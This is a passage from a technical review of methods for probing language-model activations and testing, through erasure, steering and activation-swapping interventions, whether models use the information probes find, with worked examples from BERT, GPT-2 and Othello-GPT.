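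Sometimes a researcher has to collect new examples to break a correlation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict from a model's activations that the model will answer a question correctly. If the test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore adds obscure questions about facts from before that cutoff, which the model often gets wrong, and scores the probe only on pre-cutoff questions.

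The same work compares its probes with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, length and keywords. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for signs that a model was trained on a benchmark, also calls for comparing the probe with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences. Beating such a classifier shows that the probe uses information beyond those surface features, though that information could still be another correlate of the property.

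A probe's accuracy can also depend only partly on a correlate. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes for whether a sentence is grammatical tended to do better when training and test sentences shared more words, but that this overlap did not fully explain their success.

A probe can score perfectly on conflicting examples and still track a mixture of the property and a correlate, so Klein edited one property at a time. An edit may accidentally change something else, so Klein also filtered the edits and compared them with placebo edits.

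### Nonsense words

For a probe of sentence structure, the obvious correlate is meaning. In "The dog chases the ball", a probe could identify the subject from the fact that dogs chase balls. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a test set with invented words of the same grammatical form. "The dog chases the ball" might become "The plonk frives the skell". They call these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

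"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on Jabberwocky sentences, which keep their grammar but replace content words with nonsense words. One probe predicts which words are grammatically linked. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though on BERT it was still 20.4 points ahead of a probe that saw only fixed word vectors and word positions.

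The other probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and its score is the correlation between its predictions and the true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

The probes had clearly been relying on meaning to some extent. But as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress, the drop doesn't show that the models lack grammar. A probe trained on ordinary sentences learns to use meaning because it helps, and may do badly without it even if the activations also encode the structure. Training the probe on Jabberwocky too would be a fairer test, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words. These words are also new to the language model, which may process them differently from ordinary words.

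A good score on Jabberwocky wouldn't have settled the question either. These probes ignore the direction and type of each link, so a five-word sentence has only 125 possible structures, compared with about a billion if both are included. Some of the 125 are much more common than others, so a probe can do fairly well by predicting the common ones.

### When the data never separate the two

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (inference to the best explanation). They used one benchmark per type and took 250 problems from each. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the reasoning labels and the benchmark labels were identical, so a probe for the benchmark had to reach 100% as well.

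They then used regression to remove the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the task.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. Each type of reasoning came from one benchmark, so removing the average difference between benchmarks also removes the average difference between types. A linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model did represent the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may have removed genuine signal, and they leave to future work a version that doesn't remove the differences between benchmarks.

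The study offers two other pieces of evidence. The model's written reasoning resembled a description of the intended type only 42.5% of the time, though this result depends on hand-written descriptions. Pushing activations from one type towards another worked no better than pushing them in random directions, but this test used at most 15 problems. The study does establish that the original 100% was no evidence for a representation of reasoning type. Determining whether the model has one would take problems of all three types with the same format and vocabulary, as the study recommends.

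### Correlated properties and shared activations

Another remedy is to probe the same activations for rival properties. Harding notes that this takes little compute, because it needs no further runs of the language model, and recommends checking rivals liberally. If no probe can find the nearest noun's number in an activation, the nearest noun is unlikely to explain a probe's success there. Often, though, both probes will succeed, because the sentence determines both properties. The researcher then has to check which property each probe follows in sentences where the two properties conflict. Some rivals may also be "alien", matching no existing human concept, and a researcher is unlikely to think of those.

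Harding separates this problem from another that is easy to confuse with it. Two properties are correlated if knowing one tells you something about the other across the task's inputs. Two properties share a vehicle if the same pattern of activations carries information about both. Either can occur without the other:

- The numbers of the subject and the nearest noun are correlated in ordinary text, but a model could encode one in the activation at "man" and the other in the activation at "children".
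- Tense and number could be unrelated in a set of sentences, yet the activation at the verb might encode both.

Choosing sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun agree in number only half the time removes the correlation between their numbers, but it doesn't separate properties that the model encodes in the same activations. A probe for number may then predict number correctly, while an intervention meant to change number could also change tense. Harding therefore requires interventions to leave other properties nearly unchanged.

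### Is the confusion a special problem for probes?

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that these problems do not seriously undermine probing. The paper replies to Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes for truth failed on negated statements. Yetman compares a probe that has learned an unexpected feature to a language model that uses a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT tended to treat one sentence as following from another if the second contained all the words of the first. By this rule, "The judge thanked the lawyer" implies "The lawyer thanked the judge". Yetman sees no difference in principle between the two cases, because in both a network has learned a task from a feature other than the one researchers expected.

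Probes and BERT learn shortcuts in a similar way. BERT's shortcut helps to explain BERT's behaviour, but a probe's shortcut explains only the probe's answers, and the language model might not use the feature at all.

Yetman also argues that a successful probe is informative even if it reads a correlate, because the activations then carry indirect information about the property. Cells in V1, the first visual area of the brain's cortex, respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects. "Not all correlations are spurious," Yetman writes. Yetman is right about information, and the 0.53 bits above are an example. But the V1 signals count as being about objects because of how the rest of the brain uses them, and a probe can't show how signals are used. Yetman accepts that representation requires more than information, including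 a causal role in the system's behaviour.

For Yetman, one failed probe is weak evidence, but if every probe fails, that is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the activations carry no information about the property or its correlates. A probe could have succeeded by using either. In that case, the model probably relies on something like a look-up table of memorised answers. Ravichander and colleagues similarly suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one.

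*Excess Separability* describes a more cautious consensus that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the place tested. The proof by Pimentel and colleagues also implies that if the text determines the property, the information is almost always somewhere in the model's activations. So if many varied probes fail, that is good evidence that the tested activations don't hold the property or a close correlate in an easily readable form. It is weaker evidence for a look-up table, because the model might encode the property elsewhere or in a form that none of the probes could read.

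### When there may be no answer

In the study by Sahoo and colleagues, the uncertainty came from the choice of test problems, and better problems could resolve it. Harding, however, allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of two properties the activations represent if the two were correlated in the model's training data and researchers can't change the information about one without changing the other.

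If a model is trained only on sentences with no noun between the subject and the verb, the subject is always the nearest noun before the verb. Training therefore gives the model no reason to encode the subject's number (singular or plural) rather than the nearest noun's. A researcher can then test the model on "The man with the children". If the activations encode "plural", they could represent the nearest noun's number correctly or the subject's number incorrectly, and a probe would output "plural" in both cases.

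Yetman holds that such cases depend partly on what one wants to explain. The word-overlap shortcut is a good explanation of BERT's success on common inference datasets, because it works reliably on them. But BERT's failures on other datasets matter much more if the question is whether it understands language more generally.

Harding's test for indeterminacy is hard to apply because an attempt to change one property without the other may fail only because the method is crude. A verdict of indeterminacy is more plausible if several different methods fail to separate the two properties, including on sentences where they conflict.

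## Whether the model uses the information

A model meets Harding's use criterion if reducing the information about a property in an activation, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, would make the model's output worse.

Suppose BERT relies on the activation at "man" to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". Erasing the subject's number from that activation should make BERT assign similar probabilities to "waves" and "wave".

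Nobody can directly check either half of the counterfactual, so Harding uses her proxy probes to confirm both that an edit has removed number and that it has left other properties alone.

### The ablate and control conditions

An intervention is a function a that turns an activation h into a new activation a(h). Let G_Z be the set of successful probes for a property Z that are plausible proxies for the downstream system. The intervention meets the ablate condition for Z if

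H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every probe g in G_Z,

where g(h) is the probe's probability for each label and H is the entropy of those probabilities. In words, every plausible probe becomes less certain. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 99% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that gives it 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. The condition concerns certainty rather than accuracy, so a probe that was confidently wrong must become less certain too.

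Harding includes every plausible probe because an edit that disrupts only one probe may leave the information in a form that the downstream system can still read. The output would then stay the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

The control condition covers every other property Y:

D_KL(g(h) ‖ g(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every probe g in G_Y.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a probe for tense gives "past" a probability of 95%. If an edit to grammatical number lowers this to 94%, the divergence is about 0.001 bits. If the edit lowers it to 50%, the divergence is 0.71 bits, and the edit has damaged tense as well as number.

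An intervention that meets both conditions is an ablate intervention. Harding illustrates the need for the control condition with "The man with the children". Suppose an edit makes BERT give "waves" and "wave" about equal probability, as expected if BERT had been using the nouns' number. The same edit might also have scrambled what the activation encodes about sentence structure. BERT could then still encode the number of both nouns but no longer encode which one is the subject.

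### Getting worse in the expected way

Harding requires the output to degrade "in an expected way" when the information is erased. Worse output alone isn't enough, because almost any sufficiently drastic edit makes a model worse. In an example Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If erasing grammatical number changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but a singular verb is still far more likely, so the edit seems to have changed tense instead.

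An unexpected result like this suggests that the edit broke the control condition. Harding recommends looking for such results on inputs where the property shouldn't matter. For example, erasing the subject's number should make little difference when the missing word is a preposition. She sets no minimum for the damage, but more damage of the right kind is stronger evidence.

### Erasing a property by null-space projection

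The best-known way to erase a property is iterative null-space projection, which deletes the directions that linear probes find:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and let w be its weights.
2. Remove each activation's component along w, so that h becomes h − ((w·h)/‖w‖²)w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
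5. Put the edited activation back into the model and let the remaining layers run.

For example, if w is (3, 4) and h is (2, 1), step 2 gives (0.8, −0.6). The edited activation's score along w is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so the score no longer gives the probe any information.

Harding judges that null-space projection meets the ablate condition if all the plausible probes are linear. It may fail if some aren't, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property. It isn't guaranteed to meet the control condition, because deleting w changes the score of any other probe whose weights aren't perpendicular to w. It also removes more information than necessary, since the ablate condition requires only that certainty about the property be reduced, not eliminated. Harding still considers the method useful as coarse evidence.

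Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used the method to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased each property from the last-layer activation at a masked word and measured how often BERT still predicted that word. Before any edit, BERT was right about 57% of the time. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as the erasure had removed.

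| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of named entity | 95 | 90.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

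The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet deleting that property lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than a point. The probe for named entities (people, places and so on) beat the same baseline by less than 5 points, but deleting that property lowered BERT's accuracy by 9 points. When Elazar and colleagues ran the experiment on words that BERT could see, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the drop in BERT's accuracy after deleting the property was only about 0.09, though they tested just six properties.

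The sixth property was each word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on. The method had to delete nearly everything in the activation to erase this property at a gap. Word accuracy fell to 4.7%, but deleting random directions also lowered it to 4.7%, so this result is not evidence that BERT uses the relation there.

Deleting part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions in the expected way. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Across 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times afterwards. Deleting a random part of the activation would be unlikely to cause this mistake so often.

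To check whether they had removed anything else, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label for the deleted property and retrained its output layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy rose to 66%, above its level before the edit. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 20%, so the edit had probably destroyed unrelated information as well. Even a full recovery doesn't prove that the edit removed nothing else, because a missing word's part of speech is a strong hint that could make up for other losses.

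The results also apply only to the layer tested. Deleting information about phrase boundaries harmed BERT's performance more in the middle layers than in the last one, so BERT may use this information earlier and no longer rely on it by the last layer.

### Following grammatical number through BERT

Lasri and colleagues, who had found that number is readable from BERT's activations at every layer, used null-space projection to find out where BERT relies on it. They took sentences from Wikipedia, hid the verb and checked whether BERT preferred the correct form, such as "goes" over "go". They then erased number either at the subject or at the gap, one layer at a time. These are the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

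| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 1 point at every layer after layer 0. BERT therefore relies on the subject's activation in the early layers and on the gap's activation in the late ones.

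At layer 8, erasing number at either position makes little difference. The information might be in both places by then, so that losing one copy doesn't matter, or it might be in the activations of other words. Lasri and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the gap from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to it. This suggests that most of the information reaches the gap through other words.

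They also swapped the edits. Deleting the directions found at nouns had almost no effect at the gap, and deleting those found at verbs had almost no effect at the subject. So BERT encodes noun number and verb number in different directions. This result also helps with the control condition, because an edit that harmed the model in general should have impaired it in both places.

### Closed-form erasure

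Null-space projection can remove many directions to erase a single property. Lasri and colleagues removed up to 70 for a property with two values, and Elazar and colleagues removed hundreds for properties with more values. LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes only one direction for a two-valued property and calculates the edit in a single step.

It relies on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if the average activation is the same for every label. Let δ be the difference between the average plural and the average singular activation, μ the average of all activations, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together. For number, the edit is

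a(h) = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The fraction measures how "plural" the activation is compared with the average, and the formula moves the activation back along δ by that amount. The fractions for the average plural activation and the average singular activation differ by exactly 1, so the edit removes the whole difference δ between them and makes the two averages equal.

LEACE prevents any newly trained linear probe from recovering the property. This is close to the ablate condition for linear probes, but it differs because the guarantee is about averages, and a probe trained before the erasure might still make high-confidence predictions on some individual activations. Like null-space projection, LEACE does not prevent nonlinear probes from recovering the property.

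LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance, of any linear edit that makes the averages coincide. Harding recommends keeping edits small to protect properties that nobody has thought to check. But a small edit can still break the control condition if another property's probe is sensitive to the direction δ.

### Changing a property instead of erasing it

A researcher can also shift a property to a chosen value and check whether the output follows. Harding calls this a modify intervention. Let q be the desired probabilities, such as 100% plural. The modify condition is

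D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h)) for every probe g in G_Z,

so every plausible probe's answer must move closer to q. The control condition applies as before. (When q is the true label, this becomes the correct intervention, which Harding uses to test for misrepresentation.)

Modifying information in a representation allows a more specific prediction than ablating it. Ablating grammatical number should make BERT's verb predictions less certain, but changing singular to plural should make BERT assign a higher probability to the plural verb than to the correct singular one.

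In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested such a prediction on sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". Here, "the officers love" is a relative clause describing the skater. The missing verb lies outside the clause, so it should agree with "skater". If BERT treated the gap as inside the clause, it should be more likely to make the verb agree with "officers".

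They used null-space projection to find eight perpendicular directions, w₁ to w₈, that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. But they reversed an activation's components along these directions where necessary instead of deleting them. Taking each w as a vector of length 1, the edit that marks a gap as inside a clause is

a(h) = h_N + α(|w₁·h|w₁ + … + |w₈·h|w₈),

where h_N is the part of h perpendicular to all eight directions, and α, which they set to 4, is the strength of the edit. All eight probes then classify the gap as inside the clause. Replacing the plus sign after h_N with a minus sign marks it as outside.

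The result would have been trivial if the directions encoded the number of the verb itself. This was unlikely because all the training sentences were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural.

In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, marking the gap as inside the clause increased the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. Marking it as outside lowered this probability by at most 2 points, but the probability was only 8% to begin with. In the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, marking the gap as outside lowered it by up to 16 points.

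As predicted, the edits made no significant difference in sentences without a relative clause or in sentences whose two nouns had the same number. Edits along random directions caused only small changes that didn't match the predictions. Harding recommends checks like these for the control condition, and they make it unlikely that the edits merely damaged BERT's representation of grammatical number or disrupted the model in general.

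Probes could detect relative clauses accurately in every layer, but the predicted effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8. Directions found with one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to represent being inside a relative clause in a way that is partly shared across types.

### Gradient edits, steering and swapped activations

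Gradient edits use a trained probe to work out how to change an activation. The researcher calculates the probe's loss for the desired label and repeatedly moves the activation in the direction that lowers it:

h ← h − α∇L(q, g(h)),

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to h and α is the step size. This works with nonlinear probes too.

Harding says the method approximates a modify intervention, because it usually changes the prediction of only one probe, and the predictions of other plausible probes might not change. Setting q to equal probabilities for all labels would make it approximate an ablate intervention instead. The basic method doesn't prevent changes to other properties, so Harding proposes adding a penalty to the loss whenever the probes for those properties change their predictions, which would build the control condition into the edit.

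If the probe is linear and the property has two values, the gradient always lies along the probe's weights w. The edit is then steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction, here w, to the activation (h ← h + αw). Steering changes another linear probe's score by α(v·w), where v is that probe's weights. The score stays the same only if v and w are perpendicular, so steering can break the control condition in the same way as null-space projection.

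Activation swapping needs no probe. To change the subject's number in "The man with the children", a researcher runs the model on "The men with the children" and replaces the activation at "man" in the original run with the activation at "men". If the two sentences differ only in the subject's number, this looks like a perfect modify intervention.

Harding has two reservations. Outside simple examples, it is hard to find inputs that differ in just one property. The method is also circular, because two sentences that differ only in number may have activations that differ in other ways, so the researcher has to assume that the model correctly represents "men" as plural and represents everything else as it did in the original sentence. Swapping in an activation from another sentence may not have the same effect as changing one property in this sentence.

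### A board game as a test case

In ordinary language, it is often unclear exactly how an output should change after an edit. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using the board game Othello, where the rules determine how the output should change.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

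Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer network, to continue lists of Othello moves. The network received only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

Memorised games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

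They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the network used this information, they used gradients from the nonlinear probes to edit its activations until the probes read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. If the new board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

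The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 without the edit. A second set of edits produced boards that can't occur in a real game, and the network averaged 0.06 errors on these, against 2.59 without the edits. It couldn't have memorised the legal moves for positions that never occur, so this is strong evidence that it computes them from the board.

Editing a single layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers could still read the old board from unedited activations. Editing five layers in turn gave the best results.

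### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

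| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter, suppose that one component of the activation, m, is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and another, p, is 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is:

| Disc | Player to move | m | p | m × p |
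|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The disc is black whenever m × p is 1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of m and p scores both black rows above both white rows. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. The linear probe for black and white scored close to what a probe would get if it classified every empty square correctly but disc colours at chance, which is about 76%.

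The first linear probes therefore failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property, not because the network lacked a linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A person watching the game sees black and white discs, but the network has to predict moves for both sides, and the same rule works for both if it treats the discs as "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also compared the two sets of labels and found that a linear probe could succeed even on a single-layer version of the network.

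Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient edits with steering, adding a square's linear "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the 0.12 with gradient edits. Removing a disc led to 0.02 errors per board, compared with 0.11 with gradient edits and 2.73 with no edit.

These interventions show that the network uses information about the board, but not whether it labels discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". When Black is about to move, changing a white disc to black is the same edit as changing "yours" to "mine". No intervention at that move could change one label without the other, so the control condition can't be met. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is instead that a linear probe can read these labels and that some of the network's attention mechanisms attend only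 to one player's moves. Under Harding's linearity constraint, only the probe for "mine" and "yours" would count as a plausible proxy for the downstream system.

Linearity isn't a perfectly neutral criterion either. Nanda and colleagues point out that a model of gravity might store the square of the distance between two objects. Whether this is a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance depends on which quantity we consider natural.

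The board also explains only part of how the network chooses its moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the complete board, more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler methods for nearly full boards. But steering still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without it, so the network was still using the board. A representation can meet the use criterion without being the only route to an output.

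### Subject and verb in newer models

Two studies from 2026 return to grammatical number, using edits that don't depend on a probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, object that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may differ from the model's own. They instead calculate the gradient from the model's output. For "The key ___ on the table", they change the activation so as to increase

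score("are") − score("is"),

where each score is the number that the model converts into a probability for that word. They measure completeness, which is whether the intended property changes, and selectivity, which is whether other properties stay the same and so resembles Harding's control condition. On Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, their method did better than earlier ones on a combined measure of the two.

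Editing an activation along the gradient is a promising way to control a model, but a weak test of whether the model uses the information. At the last layer, the gradient is the model's output weights for "are" minus its output weights for "is", so moving the activation that way would favour "are" even in a model that had never represented the subject's number. A successful edit based on a probe is informative because the edit could have failed to change the verb.

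Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In Pythia-70M, they found features active on plural nouns. Removing these features from the subject in a prompt such as "the men in the park" made the model continue with a singular verb, and adding them to a singular subject made it continue with a plural one. Some features that marked plural nouns had no effect on the verb, so here too the model encoded more than it used.

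The corresponding features for singular nouns were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats a noun as singular when the mark is missing. They found similar results in the larger models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

If they are right, the referee's example needs an adjustment. An activation without the plural mark is what the model normally has for a singular noun, so removing the mark from "men" makes the model predict "is" rather than give "is" and "are" 50% each. The edit works as a modify intervention, even though the researcher only removed something. Researchers therefore need to know something about how the model encodes the property before they can say what counts as getting worse in the expected way.

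## When an intervention gives the wrong answer

An intervention gives a false positive when the edit changes the output even though the model doesn't use the probed property, and a false negative when the edit leaves the output unchanged even though the model does use it.

### Collateral damage and unnatural activations

The simplest false positive comes from an edit that damages some other property, as when Kumar and colleagues removed concepts that their models didn't need and accuracy fell anyway. The usual check is a random edit of equal size. If an edit turns h into a(h), the matching random edit is

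h + ‖a(h) − h‖u,

where u is a random direction of length 1. Deleting an equal number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a looser match. Activations may vary more along a probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting the probe's direction changes them more.

A random edit of equal size is a weak control. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically around 0.04, so a random edit barely changes tense, sentence structure or any other rival property. If an edit along the probe's direction has a larger effect than a random edit, that shows the direction matters, but not which property is responsible. An equally large edit along the direction of a rival property is a stricter control.

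An edit can also push an activation outside its normal range. If activations normally lie between −2 and 2 along some direction and an edit moves one to 20, the later layers receive a value that never occurred in training. Their response is then weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary text.

Erasing a property particularly risks producing activations that no sentence would cause. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that changing "boy" from singular to plural gives "boys", but no English noun lacks number. Researchers can compare edited activations with the range of real ones, use the smallest edit that works, and check that the output is still well formed. The last check is coarse, because a model can produce a grammatical "are" from an unrealistic activation.

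### A pathway the model does not normally use

An edit can also open a route through the model that lies idle on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can arise when a researcher swaps only part of an activation. If h is the original activation, h′ comes from another sentence and v is a direction of length 1, swapping along v gives

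a(h) = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

A simplified version of their toy network shows the problem. Let x be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The network sends x straight to the output through a bypass, and also computes a two-dimensional activation (h₁, h₂) = (x, 0). The output is

y = x + 2h₂,

and a positive y means a plural verb. The component h₁ encodes the subject's number but can't affect the output. The component h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. The activation therefore plays no part in choosing the verb.

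Now run the network on a singular subject, and copy in parts of the activation from a plural one:

| Part copied | Edited (h₁, h₂) | Output y | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | Singular |
| h₁ | (1, 0) | −1 | Singular |
| h₂ | (−1, 0) | −1 | Singular |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | −1 | Singular |
| The diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 | Plural |

Along the diagonal, the singular activation has a component of −1/√2 and the plural one 1/√2. The difference is √2, so the edit adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the singular activation, giving (0, 1). The original activations differ in h₁, but the edit also changes h₂, which reverses the verb. A researcher who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the network reads the subject's number from this activation. The network also never produces (0, 1) without the edit.

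Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one of the names and stops where the other belongs. After "John gave a bottle of milk to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that parts of layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later layers use this to pick the other name.

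They used distributed alignment search to train a direction so that swapping activations along it would make the model choose the wrong name. They did this both inside the small neural network in layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the task, and in the activation that leaves layer 8. The figures are the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

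| Part swapped | Inside layer 8's small network | Activation leaving layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is whatever can't affect the next step. Layer 8's small network compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later. For the activation leaving layer 8, the researchers instead removed the part that three attention mechanisms central to the task don't use. Inside the small network, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping everything slightly strengthened the right answer. Neither was true of the activation leaving the layer.

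The table lists two checks for the illusion: removing the disconnected part and repeating the swap, or swapping the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues also recommend intervening on activations between layers, because everything computed earlier at that position has to pass through them. They expect illusory directions to be common inside layers, and found one even after replacing the small network's weights with random numbers.

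### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the first check can reject a faithful direction. In the original toy network, the bypass is a third component, h₃ = x, and swapping h₃ alone is the obvious way to change what the network uses. But the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this remainder keeps only 20% of the effect.

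That figure assumes the remainder isn't rescaled to length 1. The swap that Makelov and colleagues define uses a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, h₃ keeps its whole effect. The illusory diagonal does too, because with a single output number, only one direction is left once the disconnected part is removed. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40%, more than the faithful direction does. So the check doesn't distinguish the two in the toy network, with or without rescaling.

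Wu and colleagues argue more generally that activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the next step, so a real representation will usually have a disconnected part. They also doubt the GPT-2 result, because swapping along the direction inside layer 8 changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of the model contribute to this task, so a part that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

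Another experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, changed the model's completion of sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so success was almost guaranteed and the direction might not work for any other fact.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden components can make the illusory direction take the role of the faithful one. In a real model, they rely on the boundaries between components, and argue that a subspace is an unlikely mechanism if another always cancels its effects. The evidence from GPT-2 is more convincing than the toy example, because removing the disconnected part and swapping the whole activation support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues also agree with them on where the information is. They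 changed the model's choice in about 70% of cases by swapping a direction in the activation leaving layer 8, and in about 4% by swapping one inside that layer's small network.

### Information that survives the edit

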